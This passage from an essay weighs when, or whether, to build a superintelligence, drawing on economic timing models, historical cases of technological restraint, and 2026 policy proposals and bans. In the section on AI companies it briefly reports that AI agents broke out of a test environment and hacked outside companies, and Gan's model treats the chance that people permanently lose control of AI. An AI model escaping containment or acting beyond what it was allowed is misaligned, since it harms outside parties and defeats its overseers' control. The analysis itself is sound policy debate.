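Life expectancy is then about 1,059 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch and 860 for a wait of 20 years. Launching after five or ten years gives a life expectancy within about 2% of the best.

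But the model's death rate is too high for the near future. At 2.5% a year, more than 200 million people would die next year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's people. The rates differ because Bostrom assumes everyone has the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age. With a rate of 0.75%, the best wait is nearly 13 years. The true best wait is somewhat shorter, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

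At the lower rate, a year's delay would result in the deaths of about 0.75% of the people alive, so delaying saves lives on balance if it cuts the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

The launch date a person should want depends heavily on their age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that success would bring, and so loses almost nothing by waiting until ageing starts to raise that rate. In the example above, that person should want to wait about two decades, while an 85-year-old with a yearly death rate of around 10% should want to wait about two years. Bostrom adds that ill and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that prioritises the worst off would shorten the wait.

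In his later models, a 3% discount lengthens the wait in the same example from 7.3 years to 7.8, and a life after launch that is twice as good then shortens it to 5.6. He also expects safety research to advance fastest once there is a nearly finished system to study. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before putting it into wide use.

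This plan depends on the pause happening. A company would have to stop when it was closest to its goal and its rivals were not far behind. Häggström's warning about harm in the laboratory would also still apply. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, and says that his models don't by themselves support any policy.

### Whose survival?

The short waits come from measuring the cost of delay in individual deaths. In 2021 Binder published a similar timing model for humanity as a whole. In that model, the danger of waiting is that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, ends humanity first. If the chance of this is *m* a year, and a successful superintelligence would remove it, the best time to launch is when the risk from launching has fallen to *m*/(*k* + *m*).

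The table compares the two models for a starting risk of 50%, using Bostrom's death rates and an assumed 0.1% chance each year that other dangers end humanity. That chance is about three times what Ord's estimates for pandemics and nuclear war imply.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait for people alive now | Risk at that launch | Best wait for humanity's survival | Risk at that launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
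| 1% | none | 50% | 170 years | 9% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 64 years | 1.9% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 9.8% | 21 years | 0.4% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 8 years | 0.1% |

When safety research is slow, people alive now do best by launching a superintelligence at once, because they would die before the risk fell much. Humanity as a whole can wait much longer. But even on Binder's model, people should launch one eventually, because any constant risk of extinction from other causes would kill humanity in the end. A critic who opposes ever launching one would have to show that people could reduce those other risks without a superintelligence.

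Which wait is better depends largely on whether the person-affecting view is right. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed its appeal in 1973 by writing that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. Many people agree that a couple who decide not to have a child don't wrong the child they would have had.

However, the view has an implication that few people accept, which Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a century or two they change who exists. If we used up the Earth's resources, the people of the 23rd century would live badly, but most of them would never have been born if we had been more careful. On a strict person-affecting view, we would have done them no wrong, which an environmentalist could hardly accept. Bostrom acknowledged this implication in a 2003 footnote, where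 he wrote that on this view our effect on which future people exist gives us no general moral reason to act.

Bostrom has said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several theories each carry some weight. It is reasonable to study a theory this way, but readers shouldn't take the dates in his paper as his overall advice.

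### What else a catastrophe would destroy

A simple change to the 97% calculation shows how much depends on leaving out the future. Suppose a catastrophe would also destroy things worth *W* further years of life for each living person. These might be future generations, or other species if they count for their own sake. Without a launch, people keep their 40 years and *W* survives. Launching is then worthwhile only if

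(1 − *x*)(1,400 + *W*) > 40 + *W*, so *x* < (1,400 − 40)/(1,400 + *W*)

This illustration is not part of Bostrom's model, and nobody can measure *W*. But if the population stayed at its present size and every future year of life counted as much as one of ours, *W* would be the number of years humanity had left. The limit is 49% if *W* is 1,400 and 1% if *W* is 140,000, which is less than half the number of years our species has existed.

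The same formula applies to a fate worse than death. If a failed launch left people in permanent servitude, and each would give up *W* years of good life to avoid that servitude, the limit also falls.

Other assumptions also matter. The table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's simplest model | 97% |
| Medicine has a 50% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years without superintelligence | 49% |
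| Only 1% of people receive the longer life, and the rest live as they do now | 25% |
| A catastrophe also destroys a *W* of 1,400 | 49% |
| A catastrophe also destroys a *W* of 140,000 | 1% |

Bostrom says the best launch date could be considerably later if anti-ageing medicine arrived by another route, but he doesn't estimate how likely that arrival is. The assumption that only a few people benefit matters because, if Pueyo is right about companies that serve only their own growth, most people might receive very little.

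Defenders of a launch can also adjust the formula, which assumes that *W* is safe if nobody builds a superintelligence. If humanity has a 10% chance of losing its future without a superintelligence, and a superintelligence would remove that danger, the limit for a *W* of 140,000 rises from 1% to about 11%. For a very large *W*, the limit roughly equals the danger that the superintelligence would remove.

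Ecological critics fear that even a successful singularity would destroy much of the living world. If success destroyed half of *W*, the limit for a *W* of 1,400 would fall from 49% to 31%, and above a *W* of 2,720, even a perfectly safe launch would not be worthwhile.

### Killing 97% to save 3%

In a footnote to the 2026 paper, Bostrom says that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. One reader objected that the simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, yet the gamble seems worse, because the 3% who survived the killing could have children and rebuild.

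Bostrom replied that the model is meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models add some of what this one omits. He also thinks that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery would give some people very long lives and kill the others, which troubles anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

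The first reply is fair but doesn't remove the problem. The two deals are also equivalent in the timing model, and if safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year, the model's optimal launch comes at a 32% risk. The second reply suits a bystander better than a company, because a company that launches a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on people and, as Häggström would add, hasn't asked them. The point about equality is sound, but it concerns who survives, while the objection is mainly about whether humanity survives.

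Other critics say that the model leaves out what living people want. Parents care what happens to their children after they die, and many people without children don't want the world to end. Bostrom discusses love for relatives and thinks it makes little difference on average, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. This answers the point about relatives, but no opposing wish offsets the wish that humanity should continue. Someone can have that wish without believing that possible people have any claim on us, and it works like *W* in the formula.

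### How much risk is wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept for faster economic growth. He starts from estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year.

Jones considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Running it for a year gains 10% of a year's consumption. It also loses 1% of a year of life, which people value at six times a year's consumption, so the loss is 6%, less than the gain. As people grow richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to consumption, and they should stop running the AI when the ratio reaches ten. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should never start. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration.

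How soon the ratio reaches ten depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years. People become 55 times richer but face a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, extra consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit, and the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have faced a 4% risk of extinction.

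In his second model, AI brings all its danger at once. The table gives the highest risk that Jones finds worth taking.

| Value of γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI brings infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth adds little value on Jones's scale. A year of life for an average American scores 6, and a year with infinite wealth scores 7. The gain is a seventh of the higher score, or 14%. Ordinary growth would produce roughly half of that gain anyway, so the limit is 7%. This result is close to McKibben's claim that people in rich countries already have enough.

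Poor people have more to gain. Someone who consumes a fifth as much as the average American scores 2, so infinite wealth would more than triple the value of their life. But most of that gain comes from reaching the average American's level of consumption, which ordinary growth or redistribution could achieve without a singularity.

Longer lives raise the limit on acceptable risk much more than wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does. Giving more weight to future generations can raise the limit further, because all of them would also live longer. If the discount rate is low enough, halving the death rate makes a risk above 90% worth taking even when γ is 3. Without the medical benefit, the limit falls towards zero as future generations are given more weight.

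This may be a serious problem for critics who appeal to future generations, but only if there is no safer way to get the benefit. If people could halve the death rate a century later with little risk, they would have no reason to risk the whole future to halve it now. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing. After a coding error was corrected in August 2025, pausing turned out to be best in some cases.

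### Could faster growth be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question the assumption that slowing down is safe. Aschenbrenner, who founded an investment fund that bets on AI, has an interest in the answer, but the mathematics is easy to follow. If each level of technology carries a certain yearly danger, the total danger depends on how long people spend at each level:

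total danger = sum over all levels of (danger per year × years spent there)

Suppose humanity has to pass through a century of new technologies that expose it to a 0.2% risk of extinction each year. Its chance of dying out along the way would be 18%. Moving twice as fast would shorten the danger to 50 years and reduce that chance to about 10%. If humanity stopped halfway, it would stay in danger forever and eventually die out.

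They add that richer societies will pay more for safety, because each extra purchase matters less to them and they have a better future to protect. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar one that some economists have found in pollution. An updated version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high.

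The result holds only if the danger eventually falls towards zero and all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates but safety measures do not, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. A race to build superintelligence could easily resemble this example, because it speeds up AI much more than it speeds up laws or international agreements.

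The simple argument also applies only to "state risk", the danger of living with a technology. Building a superintelligence also carries "transition risk", the danger of taking the step itself. If each step has a fixed chance of causing disaster, taking the steps faster doesn't make them safer, while stopping would avoid the risk from later steps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that it is uncertain how acceleration affects transition risk, though good policy widens the conditions under which acceleration helps.

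The philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model, in which danger came from consumption. According to a summary of Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, he thought technology was a more plausible source of the worst dangers, so the model gave no strong reason to expect those dangers to fall. The newer model makes danger depend on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the objection.

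This line of work still relies on people to make the policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that such work describes an economy in which humans remain in charge, and that a failure to coordinate could stop them from buying the safety they want. After an intelligence explosion, humans might no longer be in charge.

### Does progress bring the end closer?

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord examined a more general argument for speed. If people bring all future progress forward by a year, every later generation is a year further ahead, and the total benefit could be enormous. Ord showed that the value of advancing progress depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity.

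Suppose a year of humanity's existence is worth 1 today and will be worth 10 at the end of history. Bringing progress forward by a year means skipping a year at today's level. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because of an asteroid, it gains an extra year at the final level, for a net benefit of 9. If humanity ends when it reaches some dangerous technology, the end also comes a year sooner, so there is no extra year and the net effect is a loss of 1.

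The calculation assumes that acceleration changes only the timing of progress, not its direction. Ord thinks we know too little about how humanity will end to say whether speeding up progress in this way is good. He suggests changing its direction by advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. A critic of the singularity could agree and want faster work on vaccines and clean energy but slower work on superintelligence.

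Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument covers an intermediate case, in which speed affects the chance of reaching the outcome at all. Speed helps if most of the danger comes from living with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, but it gains little if most of the danger comes from building a superintelligence, unless the superintelligence would also remove the other dangers.

### How fast can safety research work?

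All the timing models depend on how quickly research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies what happens when a regulator has to choose a policy without knowing this rate. The paper models the 18 months that the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect between full automation of software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. In the worked example, there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during that period if companies go at full speed.

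In Gan's plan, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, and then repeats its original development schedule. By then it has far more computing power, so it can keep to that schedule with a smaller share and put more of the rest into safety. A version of this plan cuts the risk to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, but customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years.

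The plan delays development by up to a year. On Bostrom's figures, about 62 million people would die in that time. If losing control would kill everyone, cutting the risk from 75% to 8% would save 5.6 billion lives on average, about ninety times the number lost during the delay. Someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore accept the delay, if the estimates are anywhere near right. But the estimates rest on forecasters' judgements, and without new safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the safety limit in Gan's scenario allows.

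The delay is limited to a year because the forecasters think a rival would need about that long to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan calculates that meeting the safety limit would take at least 17 of the 30 available months, with all the company's computing power devoted to research. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could meet the safety limit without letting the rival catch up.

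## Can a society refuse to build a technology?

Fear of a rival limits the delay in Gan's plan. Many people conclude more broadly from such races that nobody can refuse a singularity, because somebody else will build it anyway. If they are right, even a sound argument against pursuing one has little practical effect.

### Competition and momentum

Some people think competition makes a singularity inevitable, because a superintelligence would give its owner such an advantage that every company and country has to try to build one, even if they would rather not. Fisher and Severini trace this argument to Vinge. In 1983 he argued from the technical trend alone, and ten years later he added the human desire to get ahead.

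Others agree with Ellul that technology has its own momentum. Fisher and Severini find this belief even in writers who avoid the word "singularity". Sam Altman wrote in 2021 of an "unstoppable" and "unimaginably great" future. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes explains it by demand, costs and incentives, which people can change.

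Technological momentum looks less automatic given how much research it takes to sustain. Fisher and Severini cite a study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. A society that wants new ideas at a steady rate therefore has to double its research effort in that time. Bloom's team also found that each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Moore's law continued because companies kept paying for this research. AI may soon do much of it without more scientists, but someone will still have to pay for the computers.

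Fisher and Severini conclude that if a singularity does become inevitable, a large part of the reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. A simple game shows how this could happen. Two developers each choose whether to hold back or race, and the numbers measure how good the result is for the developer choosing.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
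| Race | 2 | 1 |

If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above one half. Two developers who trust each other will therefore both hold back. If both think the race is inevitable, they will both race, even though each would prefer that neither did.

If winning the race alone were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the rival did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the game in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each side would then have reason to race even if it trusted the other not to, unless racing were penalized.

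Some company heads talk as if they were playing the milder game. US Senator Bernie Sanders's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too. Such statements are not binding, and they become harder to act on as the number of developers grows. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten did would be about 35%.

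### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for refusal. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his unease to a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a passage about machines taking over human decisions. Joy found the passage persuasive, then discovered that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, who had badly injured a friend of Joy's with a bomb.

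Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) and robotics, partly because their products might copy themselves. A single mistake or attack could then spread without limit. K. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, had calculated that if a machine took a thousand seconds to copy itself, one machine would become 68 billion in ten hours.

The other reason was that these technologies might need little more than knowledge. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large plants, which governments can monitor. Joy feared that small groups, or even individuals, would be able to do comparable harm. If a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, a catastrophe that year would be more likely than not.

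Joy's remedy was relinquishment. In a passage quoted in *Bill Joy At TED* (Danaylov, 2010), he defined it as a decision "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. He modeled it on the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He also wanted scientists to swear an oath like a doctor's and to report colleagues who broke it.

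Joy's fears about biology have held up better than his fears about nanotechnology. Drexler wrote in 2004 that useful nanotechnology wouldn't need free-roaming replicators and that nobody was likely to build one by accident. But in 2017 a small Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. In 2025 American researchers used AI to design working viruses, though these infect only bacteria.

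### Kurzweil's answer

Transhumanists objected at once. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), first published on the transhumanist site Extropy.org, calls Joy's idea of relinquishment unrealistic and accuses him of ignoring people who had already thought about these dangers.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argued that nanotechnology is the outcome of thousands of ordinary projects to make things smaller, so nobody could give it up without giving up progress in general. In his view, only a worldwide totalitarian state could enforce a ban. Even then, the least responsible people would continue some of the work underground, and nobody would be developing defences.

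Kurzweil accepted giving up narrow, clearly dangerous technologies. His main example was a guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. In October 2005, weeks after *The Singularity Is Near* came out, he and Joy jointly condemned the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome because they thought it showed terrorists how to make the virus. By then they disagreed mainly about how much technology to give up.

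Kurzweil is probably right about giving up technology in general. His argument is weaker against giving up superintelligence, because the most powerful AI models currently need specialised chips from a handful of factories and data centres that are visible from space. Inspecting those sites wouldn't take a police state, any more than inspecting nuclear plants does.

This advantage may not last. If better chips and methods cut the power needed to train a given model by two-thirds every year, work that takes a gigawatt today would need 12 megawatts in four years and 17 kilowatts in ten, about as much as half a dozen household ovens. Governments would then have to restrict efficiency research or monitor ordinary computers to enforce a ban, which is close to what Kurzweil feared. A temporary pause is therefore much easier to enforce than a permanent one.

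### What people have given up before

| What people gave up | Who checked | Has it held? |
|---|---|---|
| Some gene-splicing experiments, July 1974 to February 1975 | Nobody, apart from colleagues | Yes, until scientists replaced the pause with safety rules at Asilomar |
| Biological weapons, under a 1972 treaty | No inspectors | Most countries seem to have complied, but the Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale |
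| Cloning babies, from the late 1990s | National authorities, where a law exists | No confirmed birth |
| Editing genes that children inherit | National authorities and ethics committees | One known breach, in China, which led to three births |
| Mirror-image bacteria, from 2024 | Mainly funders and scientists | So far, though nobody yet knows how to make one |

The pause that ended at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments and their leaders knew one another. They also gave up little, since the pause lasted about seven months and covered only some of their work. The biologists who called for it wanted to make the research safe, and most of it resumed under rules that were relaxed as scientists gained experience. The pause is therefore a precedent for waiting until a technology is safe, but not for deciding that some technologies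 aren't worth building at all.

The Biological Weapons Convention should worry anyone who wants to ban superintelligence, because the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military's role only in 1992. Yet the United States had ended its programme, and most other countries never built such weapons. President Nixon had found biological weapons easy to give up because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal.

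Societies have also given up little by refusing cloning and gene editing, the only two cases in the table where people refused partly on bioconservative grounds. Few people want a clone, and parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested instead. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the norm in 2018 when he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and nobody is known to have followed him. But the norm is under pressure. At least two American start-ups began working towards edited embryos in 2025, and Altman has invested in one of them.

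Mirror-image bacteria are the closest match to the ecological argument. Most molecules of life can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same set. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape immune systems and natural predators, and so spread through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such a cell, called for an end to attempts to create one. They acted before one existed because nobody could recall it after a release. They also gave up little, since chemists can make mirror-image drugs without mirror-image life.

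The Dutch legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks restraint is more common than people realise. In *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 essay on technological restraint, he points out that we tend to forget the technologies people abandoned, which makes progress look harder to stop than it is. In an earlier article on military AI, he drew cautious hope from nuclear weapons, which spread more slowly than many had predicted. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Maas attributes the slow spread to norms, treaties and networks of experts as well as national interest.

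Not all forgotten cases are examples of restraint, since people abandon many projects because they don't work. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft in 1961, after about fifteen years of work, largely because the shielding was too heavy and missiles did the job better.

Countries occasionally refuse a useful technology even when refusing is expensive. Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when voters rejected it in 1978, by 50.5% to 49.5%, and it never opened. The refusal held because Austrians could avoid most of the local danger by themselves, whatever their neighbours built. A country that declined to build a superintelligence would not be protected from one built elsewhere. Superintelligence could also bring far more money and power than anything in the table, so refusing it would require much stronger checks than those five cases had.

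### How the Amish choose

Amish communities judge technologies one at a time. Each church district, usually 20 to 40 families, has its own set of rules, which members discuss and reaffirm twice a year. According to Kevin Kelly, who won the bet with Sale, a new device often enters when someone asks the bishop for permission to try it. Neighbours then watch how it affects the family and the community, and the person has to give it up if the district decides against it.

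The Amish mainly ask whether a device will weaken the ties between members. Most districts forbid owning a car, because it would take families away from one another, but allow members to ride in someone else's. Many keep telephones in a shed outside, where they are available for emergencies but don't interrupt meals. Some workshops run power tools on compressed air to avoid connecting to the electricity grid. The Amish generally accept modern medicine, and a clinic in Pennsylvania uses genetic tests to help treat inherited diseases common among them.

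This method is more selective than a general suspicion of machines, and it separates a technology's useful functions from the way of life that usually comes with it. A society that applied it to AI might accept a program that reads medical scans but reject one that acts as a child's companion.

However, the Amish choose which technologies to adopt but don't control what other people invent. Their trials also work because a district can remove a telephone after trying it. Nobody can test a superintelligence in one community and then withdraw it, so the method suits ordinary uses of AI much better than a singularity.

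### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies should delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development. It requires less than relinquishment, because it can succeed even if societies eventually build every technology.

Suppose a technology for making new viruses will arrive in 10 years and a reliable defence in 14, leaving people exposed for four years. If all research went twice as fast, they would arrive in 5 and 7 years, and the exposure would last two years. If governments instead delayed the virus technology by two years and brought the defence forward by three, the defence would arrive first.

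In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for people who fund research. Much of the work it recommends, such as detecting new germs in sewage or cleaning the air in buildings, is useful whatever happens with AI. An ecological critic could add better habitat protection to the list.

The principle of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones is hard to apply because people can't always tell which are which. A program that designs vaccines may also help someone design a virus, and research into controlling AI can make it more useful and so speed up its development. The principle also assumes that the dangerous technology is worth having once the defence is ready, so it offers only a delay to a bioconservative who objects even to a safe singularity.

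### What the AI companies propose

By late 2026 many people inside the AI companies wanted to be able to slow down. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. According to Axios, Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counts 1,224 signatories. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

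Governments have already shown that they can restrict access to AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic took two models offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials examined its capabilities.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026) supports slowing AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace.

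The speed limit is a narrow relinquishment of the kind Kurzweil accepted, and it applies to self-improvement, the step that matters most here. A law that permanently prevented machines from improving themselves without people could block Good's route to a singularity while still allowing most other uses of AI. But Amodei wants the limit as a safety measure, and his other arguments give no reason to keep it once the danger has passed.

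Anthropic has also slowed down on its own. In a passage of his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company delayed training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. He calls the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a company can hold back without being forced to, but six weeks is far less than critics want. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China.

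On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

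Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. If the model gives the correct pieces probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*)

A model that gave each correct piece of text a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Governments could check a model's perplexity, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is or how its data centres affect a river.

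Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since it does publicly commit OpenAI to the principle that some superintelligence would be too much. Altman and Brockman also say that society should decide how far machines may exceed people, which lets critics argue that machines should not exceed people at all.

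### A ban in Congress

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop a superintelligence and would pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the right to exist. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere, which is the right answer to the argument from competition if other countries agree.

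The definition covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. This is much easier to meet than the usual definition of superintelligence, and could include AI that people already use.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, justifies the ban by citing the danger of losing control and the risk of new weapons, and doesn't mention damage to nature. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies support the bill but that it has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Among opponents, ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, called the ban "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice lower prices and medical breakthroughs.

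### Local opposition to data centres

Local refusals have stopped the most construction. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks them. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American data center projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed that quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives 45 projects and $68 billion for the next quarter. These totals include both cancelled and delayed projects, and a company that is blocked in one county may build in another.

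The opposition has spread from towns to states. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban early in the year, and New York has since begun the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) finds that some governments now act before any developer has applied, so that they have time to write rules on land, water and electricity.

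Sanders's draft moratorium from March would extend this to the whole country. It covers any site used to develop or run AI "at scale", as well as suitably equipped sites above 20 megawatts. Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that protect safety and jobs, prevent new data centres from worsening climate change or harming the environment, and let affected communities reject them.

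| Measure | What it would restrain | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | Safety |
| Amodei's law and Anthropic's delay | The pace of the most advanced AI | Safety |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | How far AI exceeds people | Safety and human control |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, permanently | Safety |
| Sanders's data-centre moratorium | New AI data centres, until laws meet its conditions | Safety, jobs, local consent and the environment |
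| Local moratoriums | Data centres in one area | Mostly water, land, noise and electricity bills |

Only the measures against data centres rest partly on ecological grounds, and none of the six rests mainly on bioconservative ones. The closest to a bioconservative argument is a question in the findings of Sanders's moratorium, quoted from a 2023 open letter, about whether we should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

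The reasons for a refusal affect how long it would last. Engineers might one day satisfy Amodei that a superintelligence was safe, and a company can satisfy many of its neighbours by paying for its own electricity and recycling its water. Congress could repeal even a permanent ban if voters stopped fearing a loss of control. Ecological and bioconservative critics can support all these measures for now, but a refusal could outlast the danger only if they persuaded many more people of their own reasons.
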